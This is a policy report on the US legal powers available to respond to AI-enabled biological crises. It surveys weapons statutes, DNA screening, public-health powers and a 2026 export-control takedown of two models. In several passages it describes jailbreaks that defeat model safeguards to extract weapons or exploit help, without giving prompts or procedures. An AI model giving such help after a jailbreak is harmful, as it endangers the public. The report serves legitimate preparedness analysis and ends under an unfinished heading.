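# Legal authority for rapid response to AI-enabled biological crises in the United States

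## What would the government have to do in an AI-enabled biological crisis, and how fast?

In an AI-enabled biological crisis, an AI model has given someone serious help in making or using a biological weapon, which is a virus, bacterium or toxin used to spread disease or poison. There is no public record of such an attack, but the United States government has reason to plan for one because the leading models now do better than most specialists on written questions about laboratory work, and almost anyone with an internet connection can use some version of them.

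Part of that planning is legal. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute; the president has further powers under the Constitution. Officials may ask a company for almost anything, and in an emergency many companies would probably help. But when officials seize a computer, read a customer's files or order a company to switch off a product, the person or company affected can go to court, and the government then has to name the law that permitted the act. Authority for one act does not extend to others, so a power to stop a parcel of DNA does not let officials read the buyer's conversations with a chatbot. Few specific powers apply to AI models. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for making a developer stop deploying a model.

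### Hosted models, open-weight models and jailbreaks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce answers. The model weights are the very long list of numbers that results from this learning. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can refuse or record any question, close an account or shut down the whole service. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that the large companies run software that detects and blocks suspicious questions, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts and vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

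An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can remove those refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model on their own computers.

*Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies obtained detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. In some cases they used known jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. In a crisis, officials and a company could easily have the same argument about whether an alarming transcript is dangerous.

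### How much help the models give

AI models do very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that leading experts averaged 22% on one widely used virology test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61% and novices helped by a model scored only 28%. So the novices missed much of the help the models could have given them.

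Laboratory work is harder still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen questions and answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A pooled estimate, made after the fact, put its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible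 range of 0.74 to 2.62.

That result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. On the other hand, nobody in the trial had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later read the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

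Developers' own assessments of 2026 models are less reassuring. In June 2026, Anthropic published the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company rated the model CB-1, its level for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also rated Claude Opus 5 CB-1.

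The Greek news site Enikos.gr, summarising a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis, reports that Anthropic blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist quoted in the analysis, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and worries more about models built specifically for biology. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself.

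Mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The 2026 models plausibly give trained, well-funded people much more help, but how much they help novices is unknown because no comparable trial with these models has appeared. This uncertainty matters for the law because emergency powers usually depend on a finding of danger. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear line, and notes that policymakers have not decided who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. An official would probably have to sign an order while experts still disagreed about whether it was needed.

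### Three cases

The legal problems differ with where the model is and who controls it. Three hypothetical cases separate them.

In Case A, an American company runs a hosted model. A jailbreak spreads online, and the model begins to give serious weapons help to anyone who uses it. Those users include Americans at home and foreigners abroad. The company can shut the model off in minutes, but it may think government officials are overreacting.

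In Case B, a developer has published a model's weights, and someone later finds that the model can give the same help. By then, there are copies on private computers in many countries.

In Case C, investigators learn that a suspect is running an AI model on a server rented from an American company and has ordered DNA. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order and ship it. Synthesis screening is supposed to catch dangerous orders by checking both the order and the customer, but the Belfer Center reports that federal screening requirements do not apply to the whole private market. Homeland Security Newswire lists a later *Science* article reporting new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

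Case B has the longest history in the policy literature. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an incautious developer's own tests show that its model has dangerous biological capabilities. Its engineers add safeguards, and some of its scientists object that future techniques might defeat them. The executives side with more optimistic colleagues, and the company publishes the weights. Within a few months, someone finds an inexpensive way around the safeguards. The model then reduces the expertise needed to make a biological weapon and helps buyers get past DNA screening.

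Wasil and colleagues offer little guidance on what to do after that point. For a different scenario, in which a company is losing control of a model it still holds, they list steps for the first 48 hours: halt development, secure the weights, and convene experts. For the open-weight scenario they list only prevention, reasoning that nobody can "unrelease" weights. The scenario is illustrative, and they do not estimate its likelihood. Their ten recommendations include hotlines, drills, embedded auditors and clearer agency roles, but none cites an existing statute under which an official could order a takedown, meaning an end to access to a hosted model or the removal of weights from a site that distributes them.

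Nobody has measured how long each possible measure stays useful, but rough windows follow from the way copies, parcels and log files behave.

| Measure | Case A: hosted model | Case B: published weights | Case C: suspect, rented server, DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Hours, while users are still getting answers | Days, and only at companies that host a copy for others | Hours, through the company that rents out the server |
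| Remove weights | Relevant only if someone has stolen them | Best in the first hours after release; months later it merely slows new users | After investigators have copied the evidence |
| Stop a DNA order | Days, once logs point to a buyer | For as long as the weights circulate | Until the parcel ships, often a matter of days |
| Identify a user | Days to weeks, before the provider deletes its logs | Rarely possible, since private copies leave no central log | Hours, from rental, payment and order records |
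| Disable a server | Hours; the provider can do it more cleanly | Little use, with copies on many machines | Hours, at the risk of alerting the suspect |
| Warn the public | Once access is off, or the warning advertises the jailbreak | Days, starting with DNA suppliers and laboratories | As soon as the suspect may hold a finished pathogen |

The measures conflict with one another. If officials in Case C switch off the server at once, they may lose the evidence on it and tip off the suspect's associates, but if they wait, the DNA may arrive. If officials in Case B issue a public warning so that DNA suppliers know what to look for, they also reveal to everyone else which model to download. Most of the useful measures in Case B concern physical things, because the government can still stop a parcel long after it can no longer recall the weights.

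### Why biology differs from cybersecurity

The nearest precedent is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that this was in some ways an easy case. Organisations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them, and a few weeks' head start may have been all they needed. Developing vaccines, building resilient infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer. Once a model's weights are published, officials can no longer give defenders more time by delaying its release.

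A 2025 exercise at the Munich Security Conference illustrates how far a vaccine could lag behind an outbreak. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes a fictional extremist group that poses as a biotechnology start-up, buys synthetic DNA and engineers a virus with AI tools. When the exercise opens, in July 2026, there have been about 55,000 reported cases and 821 deaths. Vaccine distribution begins thirteen months later, after more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. These figures were chosen for the exercise with the help of an epidemic model, so they are not a forecast. Even though the scenario assumes that AI speeds up vaccine development, the vaccine arrives after most of the damage.

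AI-written attack code can run as soon as someone has it, but biological harm takes longer because, as SecureBio points out, it requires physical execution, with materials, equipment and laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) likewise treats access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. The government may therefore have only hours to stop a model from giving out dangerous knowledge, which cannot be taken back, but days or weeks to find the person who received it. Officials can make use of those days or weeks only if the law lets them see the logs, the payment records and the DNA orders.

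### The pace of ordinary law

Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for these windows. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. Comment periods commonly run for 30 to 60 days, and the whole process often takes more than a year. An agency can skip much of this for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly, and it gives the agency no power that Congress has not already granted. The 14 experts in the Munich exercise judged traditional regulation too slow even for the long-term governance of AI-enabled biological threats, and a crisis measured in hours allows far less time.

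A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, although a defendant in a civil case usually has 21 days to answer the complaint. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. The government would still need a legal claim against the company, and the company can use the same procedure to block an order from the government.

Much of the available time may also pass before any lawyer sees the problem. Wasil and colleagues warn that the government might have only days or weeks to respond, and that a staffer who receives an alarming report may not know whom to tell. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that executives who find a dangerous capability in their own model might hesitate to approach an administration whose reaction they cannot predict.

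Federal officials can act within hours when they believe they already have the legal authority. In June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, and the company shut the model off worldwide. To act that fast, officials must either have pre-positioned authority (a power whose trigger, limits and review were settled before the crisis) or stretch a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

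## What do biological-weapons and public-health laws allow?

In an AI-enabled biological crisis, officials would probably turn first to the laws Congress wrote for biological dangers. These laws give them strong powers over a person who is making a weapon and over the pathogen itself, weaker powers over a DNA order that may be harmless, and almost none over an AI model.

### The weapons crimes

The central criminal provision is § 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Section 175, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", attempts to do so, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so.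 Other provisions of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* cover possession, seizure, injunctions and teaching.

| Provision | What it covers | What the government must show | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 175(a) | Making, moving or holding an agent, toxin or delivery system, or helping an organisation do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Prosecute; up to life in prison |
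| § 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system | Knowing possession of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Prosecute; up to 10 years |
| § 176 | Agents, toxins and delivery systems | Probable cause of a link to § 175, or no apparent peaceful justification | Seize with a warrant; in an emergency, seize and destroy without one |
| § 177 | Conduct under § 175, preparation for it, and unjustified agents | Varies with the ground | Ask a court for an injunction |
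| § 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making weapons of mass destruction | Intent that the information serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | Prosecute; up to 20 years |

The phrase "for use as a weapon" covers any purpose other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful aim, so prosecutors need not prove that the suspect had chosen a target. They must still prove what the suspect wanted the material for, which they may not know in the first hours of a case. Section 175(b), which Congress added in October 2001, eases this problem by making it a crime merely to keep a dangerous culture without a reasonable explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes it as a broader prohibition than § 175(a).

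Police can also act before any pathogen exists, because an attempt is itself a crime. In 2015 a New York jury convicted Cheng Le, who had tried to buy the poison ricin on the dark web. His supplier was an undercover FBI agent, and the FBI delivered fake ricin.

A biological agent is any microorganism or infectious substance capable of causing death or disease, or any "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of one. None of these provisions depends on a list of known germs, so a virus that an AI model helped to design counts even if nobody has seen it before.

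It is harder to say whether the law covers a tube of synthetic DNA. In the definition of a biological agent, the words "capable of causing" come after "component" and could describe either the component or the microorganism. If they describe the component, a fragment that cannot infect anyone is not covered until someone assembles it into something dangerous. If they describe the microorganism, a fragment of a dangerous virus is enough. Congress added the word "synthesized" in 2002, which somewhat favours the broader reading. But related organisms share a lot of DNA, so that reading could make ordinary laboratory supplies biological agents. The government would have a much easier case with a complete viral genome from which a laboratory can produce live virus than with a short piece.

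An AI model fits none of the definitions. A delivery system must be either equipment "specifically designed" to spread an agent or toxin, or a vector, meaning an organism or molecule that can carry one to a host. A general-purpose chatbot is neither. This limits § 176, otherwise the most drastic power in the group. In exigent circumstances (an emergency that lets officials search or seize without first getting a warrant), officials with probable cause may use it to seize and destroy a suspect's vials and sprayers, but not to wipe a laptop or a rented server.

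### Could a court order a developer to stop?

The company in Case A has no hostile purpose. Section 177 looks useful here because it is a civil remedy. The government can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without charging anyone with a crime. Whether the judge would grant it depends on the legal ground the government relies on.

The easiest ground for the government to prove covers people who make, transfer or hold biological agents that have no apparent peaceful justification. The government does not have to show a hostile purpose, and the defendant has to prove a peaceful one. An AI developer has model weights but no biological agents, so the government cannot use this ground against it.

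Section 177 also covers the conduct that § 175 forbids, as well as preparing for it, soliciting it or conspiring in it. Because the developer is not making a weapon, the government would have to argue that the developer "knowingly assists" someone who is. LawAI, a legal research institute, found no precedent in its survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* for using § 177 against a dual-use technology that a third party might misuse. LawAI considers this use of the statute unlikely and thinks it is unclear whether courts would accept that creating a dual-use model amounts to knowing assistance.

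The government's position could improve quickly, though, because what the company knows can change within a day. At first, it may know only that somebody could misuse its model. The FBI may then bring it transcripts in which a particular group gets weapons help through a particular jailbreak. If the company still left the jailbreak open and the group's accounts running, it would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

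The company would probably respond by citing *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social-media companies for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies, although they knew the group used their ordinary services, had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. That was a civil damages case under a different statute, and a model that guides someone through weapons work gives far more specific help than a video site does. Even so, the decision makes it hard to argue that general awareness of misuse amounts to knowing assistance.

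The assistance clause also does not cover helping a lone attacker, because it refers to organisations, and Title 18 defines an organisation as a person other than an individual. Prosecutors could use the general law on aiding and abetting, but they would have to prove that the helper intended to help the crime succeed.

The government would therefore have a plausible case under § 177 against a developer that keeps serving an identified weapons group after a specific warning. It would have a weak case for shutting off a model for everyone on the grounds that unknown people might be misusing it, and such an order would also face free-speech objections under the First Amendment.

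An injunction against the suspect is a more realistic use of § 177. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the defendant. If a judge ordered a suspect to stop all work on a pathogen, the government could send the order to his AI provider, server company and DNA suppliers. They would then have a strong reason to close his accounts, and the AI model would stay available to everyone else.

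If a foreign terrorist organisation is using the model, the government has a better option than § 177. Section 2339B of title 18 forbids anyone to knowingly provide services to a group that the State Department has designated as terrorist, and lets the attorney general seek an injunction against violations. The provider must know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism, but need not want it to succeed. The injunction would still concern service to that group, and the provider must know whom it is serving, which is rarely obvious from a chatbot account.

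### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) comes closest to describing what a dangerous model does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Senators repeatedly tried to ban such instructions, but negotiators dropped the ban from the final bills, partly over free-speech concerns. Congress passed Section 842(p) in its present form in 1999, after a Justice Department study.

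It is a federal crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction, including weapons that involve a biological agent or toxin, with the intent that somebody use the instructions for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such instructions to a particular person while knowing that the person intends to use them that way. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban applies to companies, which face fines of up to $500,000, and that it clearly covers distribution over the internet.

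An AI provider normally has neither mental state. The company in Case A does not intend an attack, and it knows a user's intentions only if an employee has read a conversation that reveals them. The developer in Case B knows even less about its users. Users are the most exposed to § 842(p). Someone who spreads the jailbreak hoping that a reader will poison people might be guilty, if a court accepts that a jailbreak is information about making a weapon.

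Prosecution has also become harder since the 2003 analysis because the definition of a crime of violence has narrowed. It then included felonies that by their nature carry a substantial risk of force, but the Supreme Court held that part too vague in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The definition now covers only crimes that have the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. Merely possessing a pathogen probably does not qualify, so prosecutors would have to link the instructions to a planned attack.

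Section 2339A, on material support for terrorism, avoids this problem. It covers services and expert advice that the provider knows or intends will help someone prepare a violation of § 175, and the recipient can be a lone individual. But like § 842(p), it is a criminal law with no takedown procedure. It can justify an arrest or a search warrant, and it gives a company a strong reason to cooperate once it has received a specific warning.

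### Why a new sequence may escape the list

Authorities usually turn to criminal law once somebody suspects wrongdoing, while the Federal Select Agent Program is meant to control dangerous material earlier. Congress created the program's present form in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed 5 people and made 17 others ill. The health and agriculture departments keep lists of dangerous agents and toxins, and laboratories must register before holding or transferring them.

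Under § 175b of the U.S. Code, a supplier with no hostile purpose can go to prison for up to five years for transferring a select agent to someone it has "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. This standard is much lower than intent, and a warning from the FBI could easily meet it.

But the program covers only listed agents, genetically modified versions of them, and genetic material that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus. A sequence that does not closely resemble anything on the lists can fall outside these categories, even if the organism it produces is just as dangerous. AI tools make this more likely because they can help design sequences with no close natural relative.

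In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin, a long-known poison, because § 175b did not cite the section of the regulations that listed it. Congress corrected the cross-reference in 2019.

Health officials can add to the list fairly quickly. In November 2021, they added certain laboratory-made hybrids of two SARS viruses through a rule that took effect immediately, before public comment. But they must be able to name what they are adding, and in the first hours of Case C, investigators may have only a customer's name and a fragment of DNA.

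Section 175c, which applies only to smallpox, makes it a crime to knowingly synthesise or possess the variola virus without government authority, whatever the purpose. The minimum sentence is 25 years. The section also covers derivatives with more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, making it one of the few provisions in which Congress has defined a pathogen by its genetic sequence.

The Select Agent Program's governing statute, 42 U.S.C. § 262a(b), requires health officials to set security measures that prevent access to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. LawAI describes an extremely broad reading that would extend these measures to oversight of AI models that might help people synthesise those agents. The health department has never read its power so broadly, and LawAI expects that courts would probably reject a model licensing scheme based on this clause alone.

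### Can officials stop a DNA order?

No federal law gives officials a general power to require every private DNA company to screen its customers, or to hold an order simply because it looks suspicious. Most screening is voluntary. Gammack, writing as the representative of a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a responsible company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies that skip these steps save money and may win the order.

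Federal policy on nucleic acid screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the government made it a condition of grants. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that recipients of federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from suppliers that met the framework's requirements.

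President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework in January 2025 and in May gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the office asking whether it had done so. The Congressional Research Service could not find out either, according to a July 2026 summary by Legis1, a political news service. Companies were unsure how to prepare for a new standard, due on October 13, 2026, that required them to flag sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Eleven days before the deadline, the promised guidance had not appeared (Ram, 2026).

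The White House finally issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal *Science*, reports that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from government-approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or more. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work, but Drew Endy doubts that it will have enough money.

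The policy improves on voluntary guidance, but its legal force comes from federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress must act to cover other customers. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted by 王, hopes that suppliers will screen everyone anyway but worries that an attacker could divide an order among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only inside the United States and leaves out the many machines already in laboratories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, because American market-access rules may lead them to adopt screening too.

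Existing law may contain an unused power to require screening by all commercial DNA suppliers. A law-journal article cited by LawAI argues that the health department could do this under § 262a(b). This is more plausible than using the clause to regulate AI models, because suppliers make material from which someone could build a listed agent. But the clause concerns listed agents, so it gives less support for screening against new ones. Officials would also need to write the rule before a crisis. A screening bill is before Congress, and the heads of several AI companies support it in principle.

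Officials have better tools for a particular order. They can first ask the supplier to wait and, if it refuses, get a search warrant for the DNA as evidence of an attempted crime. If the DNA counts as a biological agent, they can also ask a court for an injunction under § 177, which covers the transfer of an unjustified biological agent even when the supplier has no hostile purpose. A search warrant does not depend on whether the DNA counts as an agent, because evidence of a crime does not have to be dangerous.

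### Declaring a public-health emergency

Most federal health-emergency laws mainly provide money, supplies or legal protection. They give officials few ways to command a private company.

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public-health emergency when a disease presents one or when one otherwise exists, including because of a bioterrorist attack. The declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it. It lets the secretary make grants, enter contracts and conduct investigations, and it helps to relax certain rules for hospitals. It would not let the secretary switch off an AI model, stop a DNA shipment or enter a laboratory.

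The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, protects people who make, distribute or administer countermeasures such as vaccines from most lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct. The Food and Drug Administration can issue an emergency use authorization for an unapproved drug, vaccine or test when the product may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available.

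Officials can use liability protection and faster approval before anyone falls ill. The Regulatory Review's *Emergency Powers in Pandemic Response* presents both as results of a public-health emergency declaration, but each has its own trigger. A PREP Act declaration, which provides the liability protection, requires only a credible risk of a future emergency. Officials can start the process for emergency authorizations when there is a significant potential for an emergency. In Case C, the health department could therefore prepare treatments and tests while investigators were still looking for the suspect.

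The Stafford Act governs federal disaster aid. The president normally acts at a governor's request, but may declare an emergency without one when the federal government has the primary responsibility. President Trump used the act to declare a nationwide emergency in March 2020. The act allows the president to send federal money, staff and equipment to help states and cities, but it contains no general power over private software or servers.

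### The eviction case

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act differs in letting federal officials give orders to private people. The health secretary may make and enforce regulations necessary to prevent communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The statute lists examples: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, destroying infected or contaminated animals and articles, and "other measures". It also provides for quarantine. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses these powers.

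A lawyer trying to extend § 361 to an AI model would rely on the phrase "other measures", but the Supreme Court made that very difficult in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC had barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay rent, reasoning that evicted people move in with others and spread the virus. Landlords and property associations challenged the ban. A trial judge ruled for them but put her judgment on hold, and the landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the hold.

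The Court did so by six votes to three. The majority read the list of examples in § 361 as a guide to the general power, which it took to cover measures that directly prevent the spread of disease by identifying, isolating and destroying the disease. Evictions were only indirectly connected to infection. The majority said the government's reading would give the CDC a "breathtaking amount of authority", and asked whether the agency could then also require free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working at home. It also wanted clearer permission from Congress for a measure that covered at least 80% of the country. This argument is part of what lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

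The three dissenters thought the words of the statute were broad enough and that the list added to the CDC's powers instead of limiting them. They also objected to deciding such a question without full briefing and argument. The ruling decided only whether to keep the lower court's judgment on hold, but the majority described the landlords as virtually certain to win, and lower courts have treated the ruling as guidance. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida relied partly on the case to strike down the CDC's mask requirement for travellers. An appeals court later vacated that judgment because the requirement had expired.

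A court would very probably block a takedown order under § 361. The order could apply to one company for a few days, so the government could argue that, unlike the eviction ban, it raised no question of great national importance. The majority's reading of the list would still be a problem, because a model is not infected or contaminated and cannot pass a disease to anyone. A user would still have to make the pathogen and release it, which makes the link to infection even less direct than the one the Court found too indirect in the eviction case.

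Section 361 remains useful against physical danger. If investigators find a contaminated laboratory, the CDC has a good basis for ordering it disinfected. It can also quarantine exposed people if the disease is on the president's list of quarantinable diseases. A newly designed pathogen may not clearly fall under that list, but the president can amend it by executive order.

### State emergency powers

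States have a general authority to protect health and safety, and do not need a specific grant of power from Congress to use it. The Supreme Court recognised this authority in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), when it upheld a compulsory smallpox vaccination law. State health officials can commonly isolate sick people, inspect premises and close a dangerous building, often faster than a federal agency can.

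Some governors have powers that could in theory be used against an AI model. California's Emergency Services Act allows the governor to commandeer private property during a state of emergency, and several leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state. Using that power to shut off a chatbot is untested. The company would challenge the order under the First Amendment and argue that one state may not decide what the rest of the country can use.

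State powers have also become less certain since the pandemic. In 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order, partly because the state's health department had not followed the rulemaking procedure. At least 26 states have since passed laws restricting public-health emergency powers, according to The Regulatory Review. Florida prohibits vaccine mandates in such emergencies, and Ohio prevents health officials from requiring masks during outbreaks. Most of these restrictions would not affect a police search for one suspect, but they could greatly limit the response if he released a contagious virus.

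### Case C, hour by hour

Suppose the FBI learns about the suspect in Case C, whose plans involve a dangerous virus, at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The times below are rough because they depend heavily on the evidence and on how quickly a judge is available.

**From 8 to 10 a.m.,** agents call the DNA company and ask it to hold the order. If the company hesitates, they cannot compel it by telephone, but they can explain that it now has specific knowledge about its customer and would risk prosecution by shipping. They should also ask other suppliers whether the customer has ordered from them, since no federal office has a complete record of DNA purchases.

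**10 a.m. to 4 p.m.** Prosecutors prepare warrants for the man's home, laboratory and parcels, which a judge can approve by telephone. If the man has written that he wants to infect people, prosecutors have a strong attempt case under § 175(a). If he has only asked technical questions and ordered a common fragment, the evidence may be too thin for an arrest, because someone who is curious or doing lawful research might do the same. These warrants do not automatically cover the rented server, because it raises separate questions under search law.

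**4 p.m. to midnight.** Agents discover that one parcel left the warehouse on Friday. They may hold it briefly on reasonable suspicion while they seek a warrant. In *United States v. Van Leeuwen* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted a 29-hour delay for two mailed packages. When they open the parcel, they find several pieces of DNA and no live virus. The safest course is to keep the DNA as evidence under the search warrant, because if they relied on § 176, a defence lawyer could argue that the fragments were not a biological agent. Agents could also replace the contents and let the delivery go ahead, as the FBI did with Cheng Le, but only if they were sure that the recipient had no other source.

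On Tuesday morning, the search team enters the laboratory. If it finds a live culture that may escape, § 176 allows it to seize and destroy the culture without another warrant. The team should preserve a sample if this is safe, for the trial and for doctors who may need to identify the disease. Meanwhile, scientists compare the sequence with the select agent list. If it does not match, prosecutors cannot charge the registration crimes but can still bring charges under § 175.

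On Tuesday afternoon, prosecutors charge the man and ask a civil judge for an order under § 177. They send copies to the server company and every DNA supplier they can identify. The order is particularly useful if he has associates, because they would also violate it if they knew about it and continued his work.

On Wednesday, an empty vial suggests that some of the culture is no longer in the building. State health officials close the premises and trace the man's contacts, while the CDC considers quarantine. The health secretary can issue a PREP Act declaration and begin the steps for emergency authorizations, even though no patient has appeared. A section 319 declaration would help pay for the response, and the president could send federal help under the Stafford Act.

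By then, officials have had legal authority to detain the man, take his DNA and destroy his microbial culture. They have found nothing in these laws that would let them take the AI model offline, and anyone else with access can still ask it the same questions.

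## Can export controls be used to shut off a hosted model?

In the clearest example of a federal takedown, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026, in response to a cyber jailbreak unrelated to biology. Officials could use the same procedure in Case A, and it would probably work within hours, but its legal basis is uncertain and no court has ruled on it. It is also poorly suited to a domestic emergency, because export law mostly controls what foreigners receive, and the person asking the model about pathogens may be an American in the United States.

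### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government's order came about 24 hours after the scramble began.

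At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that immediately requires one company to get an export licence, without rulemaking. According to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

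Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Lutnick's letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

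Officials may have wanted the models withdrawn. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they knew the company could comply only by withdrawing them. It cites an Axios report in which an official said that the government had already tried to make Anthropic pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their own defences.

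### How serious was the jailbreak?

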